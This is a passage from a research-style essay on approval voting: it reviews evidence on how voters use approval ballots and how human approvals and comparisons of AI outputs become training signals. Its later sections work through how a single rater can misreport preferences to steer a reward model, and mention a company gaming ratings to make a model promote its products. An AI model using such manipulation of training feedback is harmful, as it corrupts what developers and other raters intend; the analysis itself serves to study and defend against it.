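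The model multiplies a candidate's attainability by its value and predicts that a person will approve the candidate if the product reaches that person's threshold, *τ*. In Scenario 1a, D has 4 of the 16 approvals and every other candidate has 3. If *β* is 8, D's attainability is 0.62 and every other candidate's is 0.47. The scores are about 0.117 for E, 0.047 for B, 0.023 for A, 0.005 for C and practically zero for D. A person would approve E and B with a threshold of 0.03, but only E with a threshold of 0.1.

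Each participant had cast six ballots in Scenarios 1a and 1b for a given number of winners. The researchers fitted *β* and *τ* to five of these ballots, predicted the sixth, and repeated this for each ballot in turn. These are the shares of ballots that three of the models predicted exactly:

| Model | 1 winner | 2 winners | 3 winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ballot | 15.1% | 13.7% | 9.0% |
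| As many favourites as there are winners | 22.8% | 30.7% | 58.3% |
| Attainability-utility with threshold | 58.1% | 68.0% | 67.9% |

A model in which everyone casts the best response predicted between 14 and 25 percent. The model that weighs liking against chances did far better than both the best-response model and the simplest model of voting by liking. This seems to count against the idea that people ignore how others vote.

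But the comparison favours the more flexible model, because the researchers adjusted it to each person and the complete-ballot model has nothing to adjust. They did not test a fairer alternative, a model that also gives each person a threshold but applies it to value alone.

These two scenarios also could not separate the rival explanations well. In Scenario 1a, all four candidates of positive value had the same number of approvals and so the same attainability. In Scenario 1b, only the one-cent candidate had more, and its lead was too small to raise its score above that of the five-cent candidate. The model therefore ranks the valued candidates in order of liking in both scenarios. The approval totals can change only the point at which a person stops approving, and changing the number of missing ballots had no significant effect on what people did. Much of the model's success may therefore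 come from the personal threshold. The result is strong evidence against the complete ballot but only weak evidence against voting by liking more generally.

### A laboratory election that seems strategic

*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports a different experiment, which appears to show that approval voters are strategic. Five candidates were placed on a line from left to right, at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19. Each of 21 voters had a different position from 0 to 20 and stood to earn 20 euros, minus one euro for each unit of distance from the winner. In six sessions in Paris, groups held four approval elections in a row, and the organisers announced the totals after each one.

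The researchers compared the ballots with the Leader Rule, which puts the cut-off just above or just below the expected leader. The rule correctly predicted 87.3 percent of the decisions to approve or reject individual candidates. Predicting one such decision is easier than predicting a whole ballot, so this figure isn't comparable with the 58 to 68 percent above. Van der Straeten and colleagues concluded that people vote strategically under approval voting because the strategy is simple.

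Voters who ignored the totals could have cast much the same ballots. The centrist candidate won 19 of the 24 elections. Suppose the centrist leads, one of the two moderates is second, and every voter approves the two nearest candidates. A voter at position 4 then approves the candidates at 1 and 6, as the Leader Rule recommends if the moderate at 6 is second. Across all 21 positions, the two rules agree on about 89 percent of the decisions for which the Leader Rule gives a clear answer. Voters who went purely by liking could therefore have produced a success rate as high as the one observed.

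Voters also showed little sign of responding to the totals over time. The Leader Rule predicted 86.7 percent of decisions in the first approval election, before any approval totals were available, and 87.4 percent in the fourth. When each person had only one vote, the accuracy of the strategic prediction rose from 54 to 87 percent over four elections, as people learned to abandon candidates with no chance. Some participants in the approval sessions may have guessed who would lead, because they had already taken part in elections under two other systems, but the approval results can be explained without assuming this.

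Voters almost never approved a candidate while leaving out one they preferred. This happened in 78 of 5,040 comparisons between two candidates, or 1.5 percent. On average, voters approved fewer than two of the five candidates, even though every candidate was worth at least one euro to every voter and a complete ballot would have included all five.

### Meeting polls with and without visible votes

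People also use approval ballots to schedule meetings on Doodle, where each participant marks any number of time slots as acceptable. Participants can see earlier answers and who gave them in open polls, but not in hidden ones. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) compared about 345,000 open polls with 7,400 hidden ones, all created in the United States over three months in 2011.

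People approved 53 percent of the slots in open polls and 39 percent in hidden ones. The additional approvals went mainly to slots that were already very popular or very unpopular. Zou and colleagues also looked at people who answered eleventh and approved a slot that all ten earlier people had approved. These people approved slots with only one earlier approval 20 percent of the time in open polls and 9 percent in hidden ones. For slots with five earlier approvals, the figures were 51 and 66 percent.

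This pattern doesn't fit the Leader Rule. When Zou and colleagues simulated voters who followed that rule, approvals also rose for slots of middling popularity. The researchers suggest instead that people want to seem cooperative. Approving a popular slot helps the group, and approving one that almost nobody wants makes a person look flexible, with little risk of having to attend at that time. So people do respond to others' votes when they can see them, but not necessarily to get their own way.

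The comparison assumes that people create open and hidden polls for similar events. If organisers choose hidden polls for more awkward meetings, part of the difference may be due to the meetings. Doodle is also close to the case where strategy is least useful, because many slots are either possible or impossible for a person, and someone who sorts options only into good and bad has no reason to misreport.

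### Ballots from real elections

Voters in real approval elections often approve only one candidate. In *Sophisticated Approval Voting, Ignorance Priors, and Plurality Heuristics*, Regenwetter, Ho and Tsetlin (2007) studied seven elections held by professional societies and checked their main findings in an online experiment. They compared statistical models of several rules that voters might follow, such as voting only for their favourite or voting for whichever of the two front-runners they prefer.

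Many voters seemed to approve only one candidate, and the evidence suggested that they were sincerely choosing their favourite, not focusing strategically on the front-runners. This is good evidence that people vote by liking outside the laboratory, although the researchers had to infer voters' preferences from the ballots. Voters may also have had little to gain from strategy, because in all seven elections the estimated sincere preferences produced the same ranking of candidates under approval voting, plurality voting and two other methods.

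Public elections show the same tendency to approve few candidates. By March 2025, Fargo had used approval voting three times and was the only place in North Dakota to have used it, according to *Approval Voting in North Dakota* (Oxendahl, 2025). Its 2022 mayoral election had seven candidates, but voters approved only 1.37 on average, according to *Fargo's second approval voting election runs smoothly*, from the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting. Leaving aside blank ballots, this average means that at least 63 percent of voters approved exactly one candidate.

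Figures for Fargo's first approval election, held in 2020 to fill two seats, are less certain. The Center for Election Science's *Fargo's first approval voting election* gives an average of 1.8 approvals per ballot, compared with 1.6 votes under the old system in 2018, but another published figure is 2.3. MPR News (2022) reported that the official percentages were misleading because the state's system divided each candidate's approvals by all the approvals cast instead of by the number of ballots.

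St. Louis uses approval voting in primaries that send the top two candidates to a final election. The website approval.vote compiles reports on such races from ballot records. Voters approved an average of 1.6 of the four candidates for mayor in 2021 (*St Louis, MO Mayor*, 2021) and 1.4 of four in 2025 (*St. Louis, MO Mayor*, 2025). On the same day in 2025, they approved an average of 1.2 of the three candidates for comptroller, the city's chief financial officer (*St. Louis, MO Comptroller*, 2025). The average over all 38 races that approval.vote covers is 1.3.

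The 2025 mayoral ballots can be broken down further. Electorama, a site about voting methods, counts 23,482 ballots that approved one candidate and 11,463 that approved more than one. Its counts can be combined with the totals in Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri, 2025 (March 4 top two primary)*:

| Candidate | All approvals | From voters who approved nobody else | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
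| Cara Spencer | 23,826 | 14,588 | 61% |
| Tishaura Jones | 11,612 | 6,730 | 58% |
| Michael Butler | 8,701 | 1,359 | 16% |
| Andrew Jones | 4,769 | 805 | 17% |

Most people who approved one of the two leading candidates approved nobody else, while most people who approved a trailing candidate also approved another. Strategic voters might behave this way, because someone whose favourite has little chance of winning has good reason to support a stronger candidate too. But the pattern could also arise if many voters sincerely liked a leading candidate and found Butler acceptable, so the ballots alone cannot show whether people voted strategically.

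In a poll of voters commissioned by opponents of approval voting after Fargo's 2020 election, 30 percent of those who had approved only one candidate said they did so for strategic reasons. People can misremember or misdescribe their motives, but the figure suggests that strategic voters are a sizeable minority. Voters may also approve only one candidate because they are used to ballots that allow only one vote, or because the other candidates don't interest them.

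### How well the first premise holds

The argument's first premise was that voters with incomplete information approve what they like instead of working out a best response. There is good evidence that they don't work out a best response. In the 2020 experiment, participants were shown the relevant figures and had money at stake, yet about three quarters of single-winner ballots were worse than the best possible ballot. Voters also rarely approve a candidate while rejecting one they prefer.

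People usually approve a few favourites and leave out other candidates they value, so they approve what they like only in a limited sense. How many they approve depends on the number of winners, how much they value the other candidates and, in some situations, how others have voted. An approval therefore tends to mean that a person likes an option better than most of those on offer, and a missing approval doesn't show that they dislike it.

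Some participants also voted strategically, responding to the totals when an election looked hopeless or when they risked a large loss. A few students consistently found the best ballot. The premise describes a common tendency, but not every voter follows it.

### What changes when the voters are raters

All the paid experiments gave people some information about the other votes. Participants in the 2020 study saw running totals, and those in Paris heard the results of each election before the next. People who rate AI outputs normally see no such totals, so they lack information that a strategic voter would need and may well be less strategic than these participants. But the experiments did not observe people in that position. Hidden Doodle polls come closest, but there the researchers could not see what each person really preferred.

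Participants in the experiments also knew exactly what every candidate was worth to them. A rater has to judge an answer by reading it, and may be wrong about whether it is accurate or useful. *Divided Majority and Information Aggregation* (Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer, 2013) studies a case closer to this, in which voters in the majority don't know which of two options is better for them. In the paper's theory, approval voting helps these voters because some of them approve both options. An approval then partly reflects uncertainty, which a study with fixed payments for each candidate cannot detect.

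Participants' earnings depended on who won, so they had a reason to care about the result that many raters lack. If raters approve outputs to finish quickly or to satisfy a supervisor, their ratings may not reflect what they like, even if they aren't voting strategically. Other raters may care about the result much more than someone playing for 25 cents. For instance, a company that wants a model to recommend its products could spend time working out which ratings help it most.

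Finally, people in these studies voted on their own in elections that others had set up, so the studies did not test coordination or control over the options. Van der Straeten and colleagues banned communication between participants, and nobody in the online experiment could add candidates or vote twice.

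## How approvals of AI outputs become a training signal

People approve AI outputs in several ways. A user can press thumbs-up or add a heart under a reply. A rater can read several answers to the same question and mark every acceptable one, as on an approval ballot. Members of the public can also approve principles, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements about how a model should behave. Developers then combine these judgments to change one model, and their method determines how much an approval counts.

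### Predicting which replies people will like

One method is to train a reward model that estimates the chance of a positive reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the heart, or "Love" reaction, that users of its chatbot, Meta AI, can add to a reply. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted which new users would stay. If a user's share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that they were still active in the second week were 8 percent higher, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-up.

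Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. The team labelled a million replies 1 if they had a heart and 0 if they didn't, and trained a model to predict the label. They raised the share of replies with hearts from 0.1 to 10 percent of the data, which gave each heart about 111 times its original weight relative to a missing heart. A missing heart is a much weaker sign of disapproval than a rejection on a ballot, because most users who are happy with a reply don't react to it.

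During training, the chatbot wrote four outputs for each prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. Han and colleagues trained it for both helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They tested the three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts each. The versions with heart weights of 0.1 and 0.3 received 9.7 and 28 percent more hearts, respectively, than the version with a weight of 0. The larger gain means about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000.

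Another Meta team made less use of such reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team trained AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether a user would continue the conversation. It used only the thumbs-up and continuation models, and only to select replies for the characters to imitate. The main reward came from trained raters who compared pairs of replies. User reactions were still noisy after extensive filtering, while the team could control the quality of the comparisons.

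### Training on single good and bad labels

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on good and bad labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced a method for this in *KTO*, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. A common alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), requires pairs of outputs in which a rater preferred one to the other, while KTO needs only a good or bad label for each output. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

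KTO compares the model in training with a copy of the model from before. For each output, let *d* be the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, so that *d* is positive if the output has become more likely. Let *d*₀ be the average of this number over the outputs that the model now produces. The value of a labelled example is then

- σ(*c*(*d* − *d*₀)) if the label is good
- σ(*c*(*d*₀ − *d*)) if the label is bad

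where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and *c* is a constant. Training raises the total value, so it makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to how far the model has moved overall.

A label has the most effect when *d* equals *d*₀. The effect falls to 42 percent of that maximum when *c*(*d* − *d*₀) is 2 or −2, and to under 3 percent at 5 or −5. Labels that are far out of line with what the model already does therefore have little effect in KTO. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but Ethayarajh and colleagues note that it can also keep the model from learning from correct but difficult examples.

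KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers kept only one output for each prompt, which removed all the pairs and 72 percent of the data. An AI judge preferred the resulting model's answers to reference answers 63 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for DPO with all the data. The difference was within the margin of error. In another test, KTO still outperformed DPO after the researchers discarded 90 percent of the good examples and gave the rest about 13 times the weight.

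For most of these tests, the researchers made the labels from comparisons, marking the preferred output good and the other bad. But a rater who prefers one output may like both, or neither. The results show that a model can learn from good and bad labels, but they are weaker evidence of how well it learns from real approvals. Developers continue to build on the method, as in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), which uses it to train models that write code.

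When raters disagree about two outputs, KTO with equal weights for good and bad labels shifts the model towards the majority's choice. DPO also shifts the model that way, but the shift may be too small to make the majority's choice the more likely output. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer A to B and DPO's drift penalty is set at 0.1. If the original model was more than about 58 times as likely to produce B as A, the trained model will still produce B more often.

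### Ten raters and three outputs

Suppose ten raters judge three outputs, A, B and C:

| Raters | Ranking, best first | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A |
| 3 | C, B, A | B and C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B |

A developer could count raters' opinions in at least three ways. One is the Borda rule, which here gives an output 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place.

| Counting rule | A | B | C |
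|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| One favourite each | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Borda points | 8 | 13 | 9 |

B comes first by approvals and by Borda points, but A comes first if each rater names only a favourite. A ranks above C by approvals but below it by Borda points.

The difference between approvals and Borda points matters in practice because pairwise choices, which are more common than approvals, would lead to the Borda order. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, B would average 65 percent support against the other outputs, C 45 percent and A 40 percent. If the developer switched from pairwise choices to approvals, A and C would change places even if no rater changed their mind.

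The approval count also depends on how good an output must be for raters to approve it. If all ten approved their top two outputs, B would have 10 approvals, C 6 and A 4, so C would again be ahead of A. Even with complete rankings, the winner can depend on how they are counted. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three established ways of counting the same rankings produce three different winners.

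### How training differs from an election

In an approval election, B would win and the other two outputs would get nothing. A reward model that predicted this group's approval rates perfectly would instead score B at 0.6, A at 0.4 and C at 0.3. Under the formula from Halpern and colleagues, in which β sets how hard training pushes, three outputs that were equally likely at first would end up with roughly these probabilities:

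| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| β = 10 | 11% | 84% | 4% |
| β = 10, with one more approval for A | 26% | 71% | 4% |

The extra approval in the last row would not change the result of an election, because B would still lead by 6 to 5, but in training it more than doubles the probability of A. The effect is this large only because there are just ten raters. With a thousand, one approval would change a score by 0.001, and even with β at 10, the odds of A against B would rise by only about 1 percent. A ballot in a large election will almost certainly change nothing but has a tiny chance of deciding the winner, whereas a rating usually has a small effect. This difference changes what a rater can gain by misreporting.

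An approval also affects responses to prompts the rater never saw. The reward model learns which features go with approval and gives higher scores to any output that has them. In Meta's test, the versions trained on hearts produced more cheerful replies with about half as many follow-up questions. Every user assigned to those versions got the new style, including people who never added a heart. Someone who adds a heart to a kind farewell can't know which other conversations it will influence.

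### When several answers are acceptable

People often approve several answers when they can. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia, where people of different ethnic, religious and regional backgrounds may reasonably want different answers. The researchers collected recurring topics from Malaysian online discussions, used an AI model to turn them into prompts on sensitive subjects, and had AI models write three answers to each prompt. Raters marked each answer acceptable or not and explained why. The researchers let them accept any number of answers and told them there was no single correct one. The final data covered 20 raters and 107 prompts, with three raters for each prompt.

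On 85 of the prompts (79 percent), at least two of the three answers had majority approval (two or more raters). Another 21 prompts had exactly one such answer, and one prompt had none. Raters accepted more than one answer to a prompt 70 percent of the time. For instance, all three raters accepted an answer that gave practical advice on expressing solidarity with Gaza at work, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principles against career obligations.

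Chua and colleagues argue that training towards a single best answer discards alternatives that most raters support. If only the top answer to each prompt counted, the answer in position A would win 57 times, B 36 times and C 14 times. But a majority of raters accepted A on 79 prompts, B on 80 and C on 73. Ties may explain part of A's apparent lead, since 44 prompts had no single top answer.

The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the raters accepted 65 percent of all the answers. If each rater had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the 79 percent figure doesn't show that they agree on which ones.

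These raters were also less selective than the voters in the earlier experiments, who usually approved a few favourites. This may be partly because the raters judged each answer separately, no answer would win, and nobody's pay depended on the result.

Unlike a forced choice between two answers, approvals can record that a rater likes both. Hard training can still nearly eliminate one of them. If all three raters accept one answer and two of them accept another, the approval rates are 1 and about 0.67. Starting from equal probabilities, the model would produce the first answer 58 percent of the time with β at 1, but 97 percent of the time with β at 10. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing several answers with a multi-winner voting rule and listing them all in one reply.

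### Agreeing with principles

People can also vote on the principles a model should follow, rather than on its outputs. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited 1,002 American adults. Participants could agree with, disagree with or pass on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could propose their own. After the organisers removed duplicates and unsuitable proposals, 275 statements remained. Participants cast 38,252 votes in all.

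The organisers used software to sort participants into two groups whose members voted similarly. They scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and 90 percent of the larger group and 50 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Its score is 0.45, although 77 percent of all participants agree. A statement with 70 percent agreement in both groups scores 0.49 and ranks higher.

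The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing list of principles. This put the cut-off score at 0.723, which a statement could reach with 85 percent agreement in each group. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that". An AI model then used these instructions to compare outputs, and its choices became training data. The model trained on this data did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained in the same way on Anthropic's principles, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

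This process is closer to an election with many winners. A vote helps decide whether a principle makes the list, but the principle's level of support has no effect after that. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of giving higher-scoring principles more weight in training. Once on the list, a principle applies to everyone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that it governs the model even when the user voted against it.

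OpenAI has tried more detailed forms of feedback. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each prompt. OpenAI compared their rankings with its published guidelines for model behaviour and used the disagreements to propose changes.

The same people rated criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) combined these ratings into a scoring guide for each prompt. They multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counted twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. They caution that other ways of combining the ratings would produce different guides and scores.

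### Approval from both sides of a dispute

A high approval rate can hide strong opposition from one group. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose that a politically neutral answer should have as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue, and equal approval from each. They first rule out any answer if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Of the answers that remain, the neutral one has the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

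To test this, they chose 20 divisive American issues, such as abortion and gun control, and took ten prompts on each from Reddit posts. They collected the usual answers of five AI models and had GPT 5.4 write three more: one for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each. This made 1,600 answers in total. Each of 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and read one answer on each. They then said how far they agreed that they approved of it, on a five-point scale that the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1. These were the average scores across all the issues:

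| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, conservative view | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal view | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, usual answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, usual answer | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, usual answer | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

On average, each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for an answer that took its own side. The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight by the researchers' definition on 60 percent of the issues, and every issue had some answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. But some issues were harder. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for the conservative one. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "There are not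 two sides of this coin".

Because the definition treats the two sides equally, its result, unlike a plain average, doesn't depend on how many raters come from each. With equal numbers on both sides, the balanced answer would have the highest average in the table, at about 0.69. If 90 percent of the raters were on the liberal side, the one-sided liberal answer would lead with 0.72, even if everyone rated sincerely.

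## What a single rater can gain by misreporting

### Averages, medians and approvals

In the earlier example, three raters would honestly score an output 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, but the first rater lowers the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this wouldn't work if the developer used the median, the middle of the three scores, which is 6 either way.

A rater whose score is below the median can't lower the median by reporting an even lower score. They can move it only by reporting a score above it, which takes the result further from what they want. The median is therefore strategyproof for raters whose only aim is to bring the group's score closer to their own.

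A rater may also want one output to beat another. Suppose three raters score two outputs, and a developer will use the one with the higher median. The first rater thinks output A deserves a 6 and output B a 5. The other two give A a 6 and a 9, and both give B a 7. If the first rater is honest, B wins by 7 to 6. If that rater gives A a 10 instead, A's median rises to 9 and A wins. Training resembles this contest because it favours outputs that score higher than the alternatives.

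An approval ballot prevents this kind of exaggeration because raters can only approve or reject each output. But they still choose how much they must like an output to approve it. For example, Omar, who values outputs A, B, C and D at 10, 7, 2 and 1, can help A by not approving B.

Exaggeration can also return when people rate many outputs. Someone who likes about 60 percent of answers with jokes can approve every answer that contains one. The reward model will then overestimate how much the rater likes jokes.

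### False comparisons

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model fitted to pairwise choices ranks outputs by win rate, which is the Borda order. Fitting adjusts the scores until each output's predicted win rate against the others matches its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by win rate. Voters can sometimes gain by misreporting under the Borda rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters can too.

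Suppose Omar and four other raters compare every pair among his four options. Two of the others rank them B, A, C, D, one ranks them A, B, C, D, and one ranks them B, A, D, C. These are the win rates if Omar is honest and if he pretends that B is the worst:

| Output | Omar is honest | Omar puts B last |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 87% | 73% |
| C | 27% | 33% |
| D | 7% | 13% |

Omar puts his favourite in the lead by lying about two comparisons, B against C and B against D. An approval ballot would give him fewer ways to misreport. He could withhold approval from B, but to rate B below C he would also have to approve C.

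The Borda result assumes that raters see every pair equally often. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, warns that they often don't, for example because longer or more controversial outputs appear in more comparisons. In that case, Omar would also need to know which pairs the developer shows before he could tell which lie would help.

### How one rater can outweigh ten

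Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage such lies can do. Their raters compare pairs of outputs rather than approving each one separately, so the results apply only indirectly to approvals.

In their model, each of *k* raters compares *n* pairs of outputs that the developer has chosen. Every output has *d* numerical features, and each rater values an output by a weighted sum of its features. Raters choose the output they value more 73 percent of the time if the values differ by 1, and about 52 percent of the time if they differ by 0.1. A strategic rater picks false weights and answers as someone with those weights would. Raters care about how the final model behaves, and the developer wants to maximise their average benefit.

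Their simplest example has two raters and two features, here called detail and warmth. Output A has 0.5 of each, and output B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth, both with a weight of 1. If both are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer chooses A. If the first rater instead claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75. The developer then chooses B, and the first rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

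This lie succeeds against a published method that maximises a cautious estimate of the raters' average benefit. With a slightly different second rater, it also succeeds against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to make the least satisfied rater as satisfied as possible.

A second example shows that one rater can ruin the result for everyone else by using a feature that nobody values. Suppose there are eleven raters, and none may claim a weight above 1. The first rater values only humour, with a weight of 1. The other ten value clarity, with a weight of 0.1, and nobody values headings. Output A scores 0.99 on clarity and 0 on everything else, while output B scores 0.1 on humour and 0.995 on headings.

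| | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| First rater claims to care only about headings | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The lie makes the developer choose B. The first rater gains 0.1, and the other ten together lose 0.99. If B had less humour, its true total could be arbitrarily close to zero, but the first rater would gain less by lying.

The lie works because the other ten raters have weak preferences. Each would choose A over B only about 52 percent of the time, and the first rater can claim a preference ten times as strong as theirs. The example shows a worst case and doesn't show how often it happens.

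### The cost of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that, with *k* raters, any strategyproof method will in some cases achieve at most about 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit, however much data the developer collects.

The proof turns an election into a training problem by treating each candidate as an output with its own feature. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, and Gibbard's theorem and its extension to rules that involve chance show that few such rules exist. One of them lets a single rater decide. Suppose this rater values output X at 1 and output Y at 0.99, while nine others value Y at 1 and X at almost nothing. The method chooses X, which has a total value of about 1 across all ten raters, although Y has a total of nearly 10.

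Picking the deciding rater at random doesn't solve the problem. If ten raters each have a different favourite worth 1 and share a second choice worth 0.99, a random rater's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would give 9.9. The only alternative is to restrict the choice to two outputs fixed in advance, which may both be worthless.

A method can escape this result if the developer knows more about the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose one that they call the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) is the set of weights that best explains a rater's choices. It works in four steps:

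1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from their comparisons.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, and repeat this for all plausible combinations of weights.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best if the least favourable of these medians is the true one.

In the example with eleven raters, the first rater's lie about headings would have no effect, because the median weight is 0.1 for clarity and zero for headings whatever that rater claims about headings.

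The method's guarantee holds only if the developer can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best behaviour then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative. Suppose five raters give length weights of −3, −1, 2, 4 and 6. The median is 2, so the model writes long answers, and the rater at −1 can't change that by claiming −100. But real features often conflict. For example, more detail usually makes an answer longer, so the sizes of the weights matter as well as their signs.

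Even under this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimated weight close to zero can have the wrong sign. Quadrupling the number of comparisons each rater makes halves the limit on what a rater can gain by lying. The comparisons must also cover every way the model might end up behaving. Data about good behaviour is usually enough, but a lie might steer the model towards behaviour that developers didn't expect.

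If these conditions hold, the model approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. But part of the error limit is proportional to *k*/√*n*, where *k* is the number of raters and *n* is the number of comparisons from each, so doubling *k* requires quadrupling *n* to keep that part constant. The guarantee also relies on the median preference being close to the average. If three raters slightly dislike a feature and two badly need it, the median rule leaves it out.

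### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more encouraging result in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They also assume that people value outputs by a weighted sum of features. In their model, each question has two possible answers, and the trained AI faces the same mix of questions that the raters judged.

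Ordinary training on pooled comparisons provably benefits or harms each person exactly as much, on average, as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery picks a rater at random and follows that rater's choice. If 60 percent of the raters prefer the first answer, the lottery gives that answer 60 percent of the time.

Suppose raters always choose the answer they prefer, so their choices show which answer they prefer but not how strongly. Training then becomes a separate vote on each question. This is strategyproof because a false vote makes the model more likely to give the answer the rater likes less and brings no advantage on any other question.

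If raters' choices are partly random, raters can gain by exaggerating. Someone who would honestly choose an answer 73 percent of the time can choose it every time, making the lottery more likely to pick it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that claiming a stronger preference always helps in this case. The advantage shrinks as honest raters become more consistent, because there is less room to exaggerate.

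This explains how their result fits with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues. The rater who claimed to care about headings won by overstating the strength of a preference. If all eleven raters could report only which output they preferred, A would beat B by ten votes to one. Approvals on a single ballot also leave out how strong a preference is, but a rater who judges many similar outputs can still overstate a preference by rating more consistently than they would if they were honest.

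The two papers also agree that strategyproofness can lead to worse outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that following a random rater can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the possible benefit when a few people care a great deal and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so training on their choices removes information that a minority badly needs. Wojtowicz and colleagues found a smaller loss in four sets of real preferences about chatbot answers, kidney allocation, food donations and moral dilemmas.

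Their result doesn't contradict the Borda example either. Omar lied by choosing C over B. If the model later had to choose between B and C, his lie would make it choose C more often, which he wouldn't want. But in the Borda example the developer used the comparisons only to find the highest-scoring output, so the lie did him no harm. A chatbot that writes its own answer chooses from a vast number of possible outputs, so its situation is closer to the Borda example than to a series of two-way choices. Developers may also push training harder than the lottery allows, so that an answer preferred by 60 percent of raters appears almost every time.

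Votes on principles come closer to a series of separate questions. *Aggregation* explains that voting on items one at a time is strategyproof if no one's preference about an item depends on which other items are accepted. This condition may fail for principles, since someone might want a model to be very helpful only if it is also careful about harm. In Anthropic's experiment with public principles, the statements also competed for a limited number of places, so a participant could help a favourite statement by voting against its rivals.

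### Models that choose at random

Language models usually choose among possible answers at random, with some answers more likely than others. This matters because chance can remove some reasons to vote insincerely. Wolitzky (2009), in *Fully sincere voting*, calls a rule "fully sincere" if it meets two conditions, whatever votes have already been cast:

- Adding a vote for an option helps a voter exactly when they prefer that option to the lottery they would face without the vote.
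- A voter who must choose between voting for one option and voting for another does better to support the one they prefer.

With two options, a rule qualifies if every extra vote makes an option more likely to win, unless it is already certain to. With three or more, Wolitzky proved that the only qualifying rules based solely on vote totals are those that choose each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes, or mix this with a lottery whose odds are fixed in advance. A rule that always elects the option with the most votes doesn't qualify.

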